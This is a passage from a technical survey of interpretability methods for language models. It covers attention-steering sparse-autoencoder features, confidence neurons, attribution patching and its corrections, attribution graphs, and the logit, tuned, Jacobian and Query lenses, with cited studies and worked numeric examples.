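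In an attention head, each position computes a query and a key. The dot product of one position's query with another's key, followed by a softmax, determines how much information the first position takes from the second. Liu and Deng pass each decoder direction through the next layer's query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, and score every pair of features in each head:

s_ij = (norm(dᵢ)W_Q) · (norm(dⱼ)W_K) / √d_head

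Here d_head is the length of the query and key vectors. A high score means a position where feature i is active tends to attend to a position where feature j is active. Applying the softmax across all features j simulates how feature i would divide its attention. If ten features receive more than 95% of that attention in at least one head, feature i is a "query specialist". A "key hub" is a feature that receives, on average, more than 25% of the attention of the ten features that attend to it most.

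By this definition, 40% of features in Gemma-2-2B, 54% in Gemma-2-9B and 10% in Llama-3.1-8B are query specialists. Key hubs make up 3%, 6% and 1%. These totals also depend on the cutoffs. The simulation makes each feature compete with the whole dictionary, although only a small fraction of the dictionary is active on real text. Llama's larger dictionary makes the competition harder.

The results do reflect part of the models' architecture, though. In Gemma-2, the number of specialists rises and falls every two layers, matching the model's alternation between attention over nearby text and attention over the whole context. Llama has no such alternation, and its number of specialists doesn't follow a two-layer pattern.

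Ablation also supports the classification. In 93% to 100% of pairs, removing a query specialist changed the attention pattern at its position more than removing a comparison feature did. Removing a key hub changed the attention from later positions more than removing a comparison feature did in 88% to 98% of pairs, but the change was typically only about 0.1 percentage points. These comparisons again matched features by the length of their decoder directions but not by their activations.

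A feature can have a coherent token list and also steer attention. In Gemma, features with coherent lists have lower attention scores on average, but their scores overlap substantially with those of other features. In Llama's early layers, features with coherent input lists can have higher attention scores than the rest. Liu and Deng suggest that one of attention's functions is to pass on the identity of incoming tokens.

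The next layer may also be the wrong place to look for a feature's effect. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) tracked how steering a feature changed attention to the correct answer in a prompt. Many effective features, including one in layer 24, increased this attention in a later layer that mattered for the task but had more negative effects in the layer right after their own.

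Attention features may need a different kind of name. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes features of attention outputs in GPT-2 small by the pairs of query and key features that produce them. The 24,576 input features form about 600 million possible pairs, so the method narrows them to 10,000 candidates before choosing a few. It works less well for some features, such as one in the first layer that activated in diverse contexts and had many high-scoring pairs.

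### Features that feed later layers

A feature can also matter because a later MLP block reads it. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) gives an example from two-layer transformers that sort numbers. Most of the trained models could still sort when the first attention block's output was deleted from the residual stream after the first MLP block had read it. In those models, the output mattered only because the MLP block used it, so its direct contribution to the logits would be irrelevant.

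Evidence from language models is less direct. Cho and colleagues report that removing early features in Gemma-2-2B disrupted the logit-lens readouts of later layers about 7 or 16 times as much as removing late features, depending on the SAE. But they appear to have summed the disruption over all later layers, and features in the first quarter of the model have about seven times as many layers after them as features in the last quarter. This could explain the smaller ratio, but the larger one is harder to explain this way.

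In Llama-3.1-8B, they selected features whose decoder directions were similar to input embeddings. Removing such a feature in layer 1 lowered its token's logit by 1.8 on average, more than removing one in any later layer. Yet early features in Llama almost never have coherent lists of promoted tokens. Input and output vectors have little in common in untied models, so much of the effect presumably passes through later layers. Methods that include those layers, such as Query Lens, might find tokens for these features.

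### Features that change confidence

The neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2 medium changed the model's confidence while leaving the order of the tokens almost the same. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explained how such neurons work. The unembedding matrix of GPT-2 small barely responds to about a dozen directions in the 768-dimensional residual stream. The neurons write almost entirely into these directions, which raises σ, the divisor in the final normalisation, without directly changing the logits.

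Suppose two tokens have logits of 3 and 0, which gives the first a probability of 95%. If a neuron doubles σ by writing in directions that W_U maps to zero, the logits become 1.5 and 0 and the probability falls to 82%. To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average, once with σ free to change and once with σ fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the effect on the model's loss was about the same both times. For six confidence neurons, fixing σ removed much of the effect, and in some cases most of it. The researchers found similar neurons in larger models, including LLaMA2 7B.

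In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested the mechanism by replacing σ with a constant, one normalisation at a time, and retraining GPT-2 models to work without the mechanism. Setting the three main confidence neurons to their average values increased loss in the original GPT-2 medium but had no effect on the retrained model, which was also overconfident. In the original GPT-2 small, they found that holding σ fixed gave estimates of attention heads' direct effects that were off by 49% of the average true effect. A single feature may change σ less than a whole head does.

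Later work shows that these neurons can be hard to recognise. Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons with large output weights, but *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that in Llama-3-8B the confidence neurons have smaller weights than other neurons. These neurons also don't account for every difference in confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same ones before and after post-training, although the models' confidence differed.

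All of this evidence is about neurons. An SAE feature whose decoder direction lay in the same dimensions would work the same way, and its scores would be nearly flat, so it would fail the entropy test.

### Features that later layers erase

The projection relies on a feature's output still being in the stream at the end. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a case where most of a component's output is erased before then. In a four-layer transformer, one attention head in the first layer writes a vector that stays in the stream until the third layer, where six of the eight heads remove about 91% of it by writing in the opposite direction. When Janiak and colleagues stopped those six heads from reading the first head's output, most of the erasure disappeared.

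Multiplying the first head's output by W_U gives a misleading result. One prompt ended "either on the top or on the", and the model correctly predicted " bottom". The head's output seemed to favour " bottom" over " top". But replacing the head's input with unrelated text didn't change this preference, so it didn't come from the prompt. Four other heads that also seemed to contribute did respond to the replacement.

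So an SAE feature for the first head's output could have a readable list of tokens that it hardly affects. A feature for the erasing heads' output would have roughly the reverse list, although its function is to clean up the stream, not to suppress those tokens.

Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that an MLP block can also delete a stored vector by writing its negative, but doesn't show how often trained language models do this.

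## How does a gradient credit a feature with an output, and when is it wrong?

Janiak and colleagues found that later layers can erase most of what an attention head writes, and a projection onto the unembedding matrix takes no account of this. A gradient does, because it measures how the output responds once all the later layers have run. To use one, a researcher first chooses an output score M, usually the difference between two tokens' logits. The attribution of feature i on a prompt is its activation times the gradient of M with respect to that activation:

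attribution(i) = zᵢ × ∂M/∂zᵢ

The product estimates how far M would fall if the activation went to zero. A positive attribution means the feature favoured the first token over the second, and a negative one means the opposite. Several methods, including OpenAI's latent attribution, rank features by this kind of product.

Gradient attribution is useful mainly because it takes much less compute than ablation. With 100 active features at each token of a 100-token prompt, ablating them one by one would take 10,000 runs of the model, while a single backward pass would give the gradients for all of them.

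Most tests of the method concern a more general form, attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023 as an approximation to activation patching. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two matched prompts and copies one component's activation from one run into the other. Attribution patching estimates how this changes the output by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two activations. Removing a feature is the special case in which the new activation is zero.

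### Direct and indirect routes

Suppose an SAE reads the stream after layer l of a model with L layers, and call the two tokens A and B. If we leave out the final normalisation, M is (u_A − u_B) · h_L, and the chain rule splits the gradient into three factors:

∂M/∂zᵢ = (u_A − u_B) · (∂h_L/∂h_l) dᵢ

The rightmost factor, dᵢ, is what one more unit of activation adds to the stream at layer l. The middle factor, the Jacobian matrix, turns a small change there into the resulting change in the final stream. The dot product then turns that into a change in the logit difference.

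Each block adds its output to the stream, so a small change v in its input comes out as v + Jv, where J is the Jacobian of the block alone. Lee and colleagues therefore write the middle factor as a product of terms (I + J), one for each later block. Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. If only one layer remains, the product is

(I + J_MLP)(I + J_att) = I + J_att + J_MLP + J_MLP J_att

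Each term on the right is a route to the output. On the first route, dᵢ stays in the stream. On the second, the attention block reads dᵢ and writes its response to the stream, and on the third, the MLP block does the same. On the last, the MLP block reads what the attention block wrote in response to dᵢ. Four remaining layers contain eight blocks, which gives 2⁸ = 256 routes.

The logit lens keeps only the identity term. Setting every J to zero leaves (u_A − u_B) · dᵢ, the difference between the two tokens' scores in the feature's list. That term is the direct effect, and the sum of the others is the indirect effect.

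The identity route also stays at the feature's own position. Suppose a feature is active on an opening quotation mark, and M compares two possible tokens after the closing mark. The feature's direct effect on M is zero, so any attribution it receives must come through attention.

In the earlier example with u_cat = (1, 0), u_dog = (0.8, 0.6) and u_the = (0, 1), a feature with d = (1, 0) promoted "cat". Now add a later block with

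J = [[−1, 0], [1.5, 0]]

This block sets the first entry of the stream to zero and adds 1.5 times its original value to the second, so the feature's direction d becomes (I + J)d = (0, 1.5) by the end. The scores of "cat", "dog" and "the" change from 1, 0.8 and 0 to 0, 0.9 and 1.5, so "the" now ranks first. At an activation of 2, the direct effect on "cat" minus "the" is +2 and the indirect effect is −5, which add up to an attribution of −3.

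Here even the sign in the token list is wrong. The attribution is exactly right, since removing the feature would raise the difference by 3, but only because the block is linear. Real models have nonlinear blocks, so J depends on the text. Some lenses average J over many texts to get a single list per feature.

### What attribution graphs hold fixed

Attribution graphs show the separate routes from a feature to an output on a single prompt, which a full gradient adds into one number. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced these graphs, using a replacement model in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces the MLP blocks. The transcoder's features can write to several later layers. A graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the features active on the prompt, some candidate output tokens, and error nodes, each of which represents the part of an MLP block's output that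 the transcoder failed to reproduce.

To compute the edges, researchers freeze every nonlinear step at the value it has on the prompt. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists the activation functions, the attention patterns and the normalisation factors. With these frozen, the model is linear around the prompt, and the edge from feature i to a later feature j has the weight

edge(i → j) = zᵢ × (eⱼ · J dᵢ)

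where J is now the Jacobian of the frozen model and eⱼ is the encoder direction of feature j. For an edge to an output token, the token's unembedding vector replaces eⱼ. An indirect effect appears as a chain of edges, which shows the later features that carried it.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) counts an effect as direct if it passes from a feature to a logit through the residual stream, or through the matrices that a frozen attention head uses to copy information between positions. The logit lens leaves out the attention path, so a feature can have a large "direct" edge to a token that is far from the top of the feature's logit-lens list.

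The graphs are large, so researchers prune them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* computed attributions for only the 7,500 most influential features. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) kept the features that together explain 80% of the contribution to the final logit and the edges that account for 95% of the total edge effect. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as only partially revealing a model's steps. Users can check a graph with the accompanying library, *circuit-tracer*, by setting features to chosen values and observing the output.

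When attention is frozen, the graph can show what information moved from one position to another, but it gives no feature credit for directing attention to the source position. The effects of Liu and Deng's query specialists and key hubs would therefore look much smaller than they are.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give some idea of the size of this loss, though they tested whole states and trained directions, not SAE features. In six models of up to a billion parameters, they copied the state at one position from one prompt's run into another's. With later attention frozen, 90% of the summed effect remained. When they copied only the part of the state along a direction trained to push the output toward the other prompt's answer, 61% remained. Freezing attention may therefore lose little of the effect of states that a model normally produces, but more of the effect of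 directions chosen for their influence on the output.

A graph also has nodes only for features that are active on the prompt, so it omits any feature that would become active if another were removed.

### Where a single slope goes wrong

Suppose only two tokens compete, and a feature with an activation of 5 supplies the whole difference of 5 between their logits. If M is the logit difference, the attribution is 5, which is exact. If M is the first token's probability, it equals 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the logit difference. This sigmoid curve is almost flat at z = 5, where the probability is 0.993 and the slope is 0.0066, so the attribution is only 0.03. But removing the feature lowers the probability to 0.5, a change of 0.49, which is about 15 times the attribution.

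Researchers can avoid this at the output by using a logit difference, but the softmax in every attention head has the same curve. Suppose a head gives one position 99% of its attention, partly because a feature adds 5 to that position's score. The gradient predicts that removing the feature would lower the weight by about 5 percentage points, but the weight would actually fall to 40%. The gradient can therefore give almost no credit to a feature that strongly affects where a head attends.

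AtP*, a refinement of attribution patching that Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues published in 2024, recomputes the attention weights for a changed query or key instead of extrapolating them from the slope. It also addresses cancellation between direct and indirect effects. If the later block in the "cat" example only subtracted the first entry and wrote nothing new, the direct effect of +2 and the indirect effect of −2 would give an attribution of zero. If the slope slightly exaggerated the indirect effect, and its true value were −1.5, the feature would contribute 0.5 but its attribution would still be zero.

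Normalisation can also make gradient attribution wrong. Suppose a feature with activation z writes only into a direction that the unembedding matrix maps to zero, as confidence neurons approximately do, and the normalisation divisor is √(1 + z²). If the logit difference would be 3 without the feature, an activation of 2 shrinks it to 1.34, so the feature's true contribution is −1.66. Multiplying the activation by the full gradient gives −1.07. If the divisor is frozen, as in an attribution graph, the attribution is zero.

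Attributions can be misleading in total even when each one is exact. Let M be z₁ × z₂, with activations of 2 and 3. Removing either feature lowers M from 6 to 0, so each has an attribution of 6, and the two add up to 12, twice the value of M. Features that can substitute for each other cause the opposite problem. If M is z₁ + z₂ up to a ceiling of 4, and both activations are 4, then both slopes are zero, so both attributions are zero. Removing either feature alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers M by 4. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, note that the missing term for each pair of components can in principle be computed, but the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of components.

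Finally, the effect may run through the SAE's error term. That term is a vector in the stream, so multiplying it by the gradient of M with respect to the stream gives its attribution. If the result is large, no ranking of the features explains the output. Attribution graphs include error nodes for this reason, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* lists them among the graph's source nodes, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. In the real model, an earlier feature can change the part of an MLP block's output that the transcoder misses, but the graph has no edge for that effect.

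### Using more than one slope

The attribution in the sigmoid example was wrong because the slope at an activation of 5 is very different from the slopes between 0 and 5. Using the slope at zero, 0.25, would give an attribution of 1.25, which is far too high. Using the slope at 2.5 gives 0.35. Averaging the slopes at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 and multiplying by 5 gives 0.494, almost exactly the true value of 0.493.

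Integrated gradients uses this average. The method moves the activation in small steps between its two values, computes the gradient at each step, and multiplies the average gradient by the total change. Work on sparse feature circuits, which chart the features behind one behaviour, uses this method. But the steps have to be repeated for each component, because each has a different path. Zhang and Wang estimate that ten steps for every attention head of an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 25 GPU-days per task. Moving all the components along their paths at once takes much less compute, but it no longer measures the effect of each component alone.

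Taking a single gradient at a better point uses less compute. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the gradient at the starting state with that at the midpoint between the two states. They used pairs of prompts with different expected next tokens and copied the final residual-stream vector from one run to the other. Only the last normalisation and the unembedding follow this vector, so copying it changes the logit difference exactly as much as switching the whole prompt does.

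If a test set includes each pair in both directions, averaging the starting-point gradients amounts to averaging the slopes at the two ends of the path. For a smooth, gently curved path, that average and the midpoint slope should err in opposite directions, with the midpoint error half as large. Across 882 combinations of task and model, the errors had opposite signs in 880, and the median ratio of midpoint error to endpoint error was −0.52. The midpoint estimates were also accurate, with a median error between 0.05% and 3.8% depending on the model.

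With the sigmoid, the pattern weakens over a large step. The average of the end slopes gives 0.64 and the midpoint gives 0.35, so the errors still have opposite signs but are about the same size. Giving the midpoint estimate twice the weight of the end-slope estimate gives 0.45. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that this weighting did better than either estimate alone in all but three of the tasks with pairs in both directions.

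Only Gemma-2-9B fitted the theory less well. It applies a smooth cap that keeps its final logits within about ±30, and removing this cap reduced the median error of the midpoint estimates from about 6% to 3%. But the end of the model is the easiest place for such a test, because little computation is left. These results are also averages over many pairs of prompts, in which errors can cancel.

### Correcting for curvature

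Zhang and Wang tested attribution patching deeper inside models. They write the exact effect of a change δ in a component's activation as

effect = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The first term is the attribution-patching estimate, and the correction adds the second term. H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes. The correction takes one more backward pass, because it requires only the product Hδ, not the full matrix H.

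In the sigmoid example, the correction raises the estimate from 0.03 to 0.12, which is still far below 0.49. But the second term is 2.5 times as large as the first, a sign that the estimate is unreliable. Zhang and Wang use this ratio as a reliability score. When the change is too large for one correction, they split it into several steps and correct each one.

Their main tests are on attention heads. In the indirect-object task, the model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and the second prompt swaps the names. In the factual task, the second prompt replaces one of the original tokens with a random one. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

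| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Corrections in five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too expensive |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Too expensive |

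In Pythia-410M, the single correction overshot and more than doubled the error. The results on the factual task are harder to explain. Integrated gradients with ten steps left errors of between 32% and 64% in the three models where Zhang and Wang could run them. For one component, the estimate should approach the exact effect as the steps get finer, provided that the output changes smoothly along the path. Either the output changes abruptly somewhere on the path, or the estimate and the exact measurement differ for a reason other than curvature.

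Most heads had much smaller errors than the top five. The median error of plain attribution patching was 4% to 7% across all heads and prompts in the broader tests, and one correction reduced it to about 1% or less. When Zhang and Wang replaced a head's activation with zero, which is closer to ablating a feature, the median error before correction was 9% to 19%.

A moderate error can still push an important component far down the ranking. In GPT-2, a head that helps detect repeated names has the seventh-largest effect on the indirect-object task, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th. Its reliability score was 1.32, well above the 0.3 threshold that Zhang and Wang suggest for flagging unreliable estimates. In a test on Pythia-410M, that threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half.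 But it flagged 40% of all components, and nearly two-thirds of the flagged estimates were not off by that much.

Zhang and Wang also found that, for MLP neurons, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature from the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost unrelated. Correcting with the local value alone gave errors of more than 750%. They conclude that local fixes such as AtP* can't be sufficient. That seems likely, but they left AtP* out of their main comparison because it works on components of a different size.

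### Measuring a few effects exactly

Another remedy is to use some of the saved computation for real interventions. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that the errors of many components have the same sign on a single prompt. They sort the neurons of an MLP layer into eight groups by estimated effect, draw a small sample from each group, and measure the sampled neurons exactly. They then use the median error in the sample to correct the estimate for every unmeasured neuron. With the remaining computation, they exactly measure the neurons with the largest estimates.

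In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% with 256 measurements per layer, compared with using the same computing time on the largest estimates alone. The reductions were between 11% and 24% in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B.

The sample has to be representative. When the researchers measured only the neurons with the largest estimates and applied those neurons' median error to the rest, the average error rose in eight of nine model-task combinations.

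The error in a component's estimate also tends to recur across prompts. Zhang, Zheng and Wang used exact measurements on some prompts to correct the estimated average effects of attention heads on others, without taking measurements on those prompts. This cut the error by 75% to 79% for factual completion in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but raised it by 52% for the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5. They suspect selection bias, because they had measured each head mostly on prompts where its estimate was large. They did not test sparse features, but name them as a next step.

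### A gradient with missing routes

A gradient can also be wrong because of a bug in the program that computes it. Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, studied how Qwen3-14B chooses among 5,651 diagnosis codes for hospital discharge summaries. The model writes the first letter of a code as a single token, so M was that letter's logit compared with the logits of all the other possible letters. For each of the model's 1,600 attention heads, Saha Roy estimated the effect of replacing the head's output with its average over the summary and the model's reasoning.

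To check the estimates, Saha Roy made the replacement for every head at ten decisions in one summary. The correlation between the estimates and the exact effects was only 0.36. The cause was the hook, the code that records each head's output during the run. It disconnected the heads from the gradient calculation at every layer, which cut every route through later attention blocks. Saha Roy noticed the fault when a later analysis returned attributions of exactly zero at every position before the last.

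| Estimate | Correlation with exact effects, faulty hook | Correlation with exact effects, repaired hook |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at one point | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| Integrated gradients, five steps | 0.22 | 0.63 |

The 20 heads that the faulty gradient ranked highest had a combined effect 48% as large as that of the true top 20. After the repair, the figure was 92%. The difference is an accidental but quite direct measurement of how much the indirect routes matter. Projecting each head's output onto the unembedding directions, as the logit lens does, gave a correlation of about zero.

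Saha Roy describes the faulty gradient as keeping only the direct path. But cutting the gradient at the attention blocks should leave the later MLP blocks connected, which may be why this gradient did better than the projection.

In a separate check on decisions between similar codes, the projection missed most of an earlier head's effect. It gave 0.33 to a final-layer head with an exact effect of 0.63, but only 0.05 to a head nine layers earlier with an exact effect of 0.27.

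Integrated gradients did worse than the single gradient here, although they should be more accurate. Saha Roy suggests that moving all the layers along their paths together puts the model into states it never reaches on real text. This comparison covered only attention heads on one summary. The faulty gradient distorted the final rankings less than the correlations suggest. In a comparison over 50 summaries, the two hooks' rankings for the later characters of a code shared 30 of their top 40 heads.

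### How well does it work for sparse features?

Two of the 2026 studies tested sparse features, and both found gradients more reliable than the results for attention heads suggest. Zhang and Wang split GPT-2 small's residual stream at layers 5 and 9 into SAE features and repeated the indirect-object experiment on 50 prompts. About 2,500 features per layer had a measurable effect. Before any correction, the gradient estimates correlated with the exact effects at 0.9999 in layer 5 and 0.9996 in layer 9. The second-order correction removed more than 80% of the small remaining error.

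The estimate is probably accurate for single features because each is usually a small part of the stream. Halving the change δ halves the first-order estimate but cuts the leading error to a quarter, so the relative error halves. In the same model, Zhang and Wang found a median error of 5% for single attention heads and 42% for the whole stream at a position. High accuracy for single features therefore doesn't carry over to removing a hundred of them together. It may not carry over to a feature at its strongest activation either, such as those that changed a logit by 7 in Liu and Deng's experiment. A correlation over thousands of features depends mostly on the few with large effects.

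In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested gradient attribution on four pairs of a model and an SAE. Among the single-feature ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the sign correctly in 91% to 97% of cases. They compared this with linear probes, which weight features by how their activations vary with a behaviour. The changes implied by the probes had the right sign in only 17% to 35% of cases, which is worse than chance, and were typically tens to hundreds of times as large as the attributions. The attributions also closely matched the effects of steering in small steps, where a gradient should be most accurate. However, predicting the sign is easier than predicting the size, and in 3% to 9% of the ablations that had an effect, a feature that seemed to support an output opposed it, or the reverse.

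Ablation is also an unreliable check on features with small effects. When Saha Roy ran Qwen3-14B six times on identical input, M varied with a standard deviation of 0.046 because the hardware does not perform the arithmetic identically each time. A single comparison therefore could not distinguish an effect below about 0.14 from zero. Many SAE features probably have smaller effects than that, and for them a gradient may be more informative than ablation.

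## Do fitted and gradient-based lenses read the middle layers better?

A gradient measures a feature's effect on one prompt, but a feature's name has to hold for many prompts. The logit lens produces one list of tokens per feature, but it treats a vector from layer 10 as if it were already in the last layer. Three newer methods keep the unembedding matrix and replace that assumption.

*J-Space* (2026), an introductory article on Hugging Face, gives a simple example of the difference. It tests Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, on the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". A sensible continuation depends on the spider, which the text doesn't mention. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The Jacobian lens, one of the new methods, showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first in layers 22 to 24. At layer 25, its list shifted to "legs" and "claws".

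### Three ways to carry a vector to the end

Each lens moves a vector from layer l to the end of the model with a simple map, then reads it with W_U. The map is the identity for the logit lens.

Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023. It learns a matrix A_l and an offset b_l for each layer:

tuned lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

Training adjusts both to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's own final prediction. This divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that Belrose and colleagues found the logit lens favoured certain tokens, was unreliable in early layers, and failed entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. Lee and colleagues tested tuned lenses in eight models and found that the average divergence from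 the model's output fell by 42% in GPT-2 small and by 63% to 79% in the other seven.

The Jacobian lens comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which a team at Anthropic led by Wes Gurnee published in July 2026. It has no training objective. The team took 1,000 texts of 128 tokens, computed how a small change in the stream at layer l would change the final stream, and averaged the resulting matrices:

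J̄_l = average of ∂h_L(t′) / ∂h_l(t)

Jacobian lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J̄_l h_l))

The average covers every position t and every position t′ from t onwards, so it includes effects on the model's later output. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the paper's main model, the team measured the change at the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes added noise. The Jacobian for a single text reflects both a vector's general tendency to make the model output a word and how the vector is used in that text. Averaging should keep the general tendency and remove most of the text-specific effect.

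Averaging can also produce a ranking that is true of no individual text. In the "cat" example, a later block turned the feature's direction (1, 0) into (0, 1.5), which put "the" first. Suppose the block does this in half of all texts and leaves the direction unchanged in the other half, where "cat" stays first. The average direction is (0.5, 0.75), which gives "cat", "dog" and "the" scores of 0.5, 0.85 and 0.75. "Dog" now ranks first, although it comes second in every text. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) points out that, in general, an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians in it, and reports a clear mismatch in four open language models.

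Lee and colleagues built the third method, Query Lens, for single features. They published it in May 2026. It carries the decoder direction through the same product of (I + J) terms that appears in the gradient:

Query Lens(dᵢ) = W_U [product of (I + J) over all later blocks] dᵢ

The J terms depend on the text, so Lee and colleagues computed them on a sample of about 33,000 tokens. Only one vector needs to pass through the layers, which takes a single pass of automatic differentiation. Building the full matrix for the Jacobian lens takes one backward pass for each entry of the stream, or 768 per text in GPT-2 small, though many can run in parallel.

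| Lens | Map to the final layer | Source of the map | Built for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Identity | Assumed | Whole activations |
| Tuned lens | A_l h_l + b_l | Training to match the model's output | Whole activations |
| Jacobian lens | J̄_l h_l | Gradients averaged over about 1,000 texts | Whole activations |
| Query Lens | Product of (I + J) terms times dᵢ | Gradients on sampled text | Feature directions |

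*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) applies the Jacobian lens to a fixed direction, ranking tokens by the dot product between the direction and each row of W_U J̄_l. For an SAE feature, this is the same as computing the gradient's scores on each fitting text and averaging them, because averaging before or after multiplying by a fixed vector gives the same result. The Jacobian lens and Query Lens are therefore similar when applied to a feature. The main difference is that the Jacobian lens explicitly includes later positions.

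### Finding steps that the model doesn't say

The Anthropic team compared the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses on six sets of prompts: multi-step questions, associations, multilingual prompts, arithmetic, poetry and typos. Each prompt required an intermediate concept with a one-token name, which the team knew in advance and which appeared in neither the prompt nor the model's predicted output. The team chose one position per prompt and checked whether the concept's token was among a lens's top k tokens at any layer. They combined the results for many values of k into a score, which would be 1 for a lens that always ranked the concept first.

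The Jacobian lens had the highest score on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step questions and associations but substantial on the other four sets. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing in the association and poetry prompts.

This test probably understates the advantage in the middle of the model. A lens gets full credit for finding the concept at any layer, and a concept from the middle layers may still be in the residual stream near the end, where the logit lens works well. A layer-by-layer comparison in Sonnet 4.5 is more direct. The Jacobian lens began to show intermediate concepts between about 38% and 58% of the way through the model, where the logit lens mostly didn't. The logit lens became useful from about 62%, and all three lenses agreed in the last few layers.

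None of the lenses gave readable results in the first third of the layers. The team doesn't know whether early layers hold little that the model could put into words, or whether the average Jacobian is too crude across so many layers. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) offers some support for the second explanation. In models that run the same layers several times, lenses aimed at the last pass didn't work, and the researchers had to aim each lens at a state that its source could reach.

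A lens might also find a word without finding the direction that the model uses for it. To test this, the Anthropic team removed the part of the stream that lay along each lens's vector for the intermediate concept. On multi-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's vector changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the others. The team also swapped pairs of concepts by exchanging how much of the stream lay along each concept's vector. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6. In all three Claude models tested, swaps along the Jacobian lens's vectors produced the intended answer more often than swaps along the other lenses' vectors.

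Even so, many swaps failed. In one test in *J-Space*, the same swap, such as France for China, had to change the answers to several kinds of question. Swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials at ordinary strength and 101 of 192 at double strength. A Jacobian-lens vector is thus a better way to manipulate a concept than the alternatives, but it still only approximates whatever the model uses.

The team also recorded directions for many concepts from prompts of the form "Tell me about {concept}" and approximated each one as a sum of 16 Jacobian-lens vectors. The sum typically captured only 6% to 7% of the direction's variance, but this small part had the most effect on what the model said. When the model had to name something it was thinking of, swapping along this part brought the new concept into the top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping along the rest of the direction.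 An SAE feature may consist mostly of what the Jacobian-lens vectors leave out, in which case a list from the lens would describe only a small part of the feature.

The order reversed on the last comparison, which measured agreement with the model's next-token prediction. The tuned lens did best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens did worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the model.

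### Why a good predictor can skip a step

On one of the team's prompts, the model had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but fragments such as "vah" in lower layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks in some layers.

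The tuned lens is trained to do this. If the stream holds "Mars" and the next word should be a colour, the best guess about the output is "red", so a lens that produced "Mars" would be penalised. The same training objective explains the failures on the association and poetry prompts, where the next token was a full stop or a line break. The tuned lens correctly predicted those tokens instead of showing the concept the team was looking for.

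A trained lens can also attribute an effect to the wrong feature. Suppose two features are always active together and equally strongly, but later layers use only the second to promote "red". A lens that splits the effect evenly between them predicts the output as well as one that assigns it all to the second. The gradient for the first feature is zero, because changing that feature alone doesn't change the output.

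The gradient also has to be averaged over many texts, however. On the Mars prompt, strengthening "Mars" presumably makes "red" more likely, so the Jacobian for that prompt alone could also skip the "Mars" step. Averaging removes this effect because most texts that mention Mars don't ask for its colour, and the effect they share is that the model becomes more likely to say "Mars".

In one special case the two approaches would nearly coincide. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, prove that if activations had a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, then

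average Jacobian = Cov(final, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

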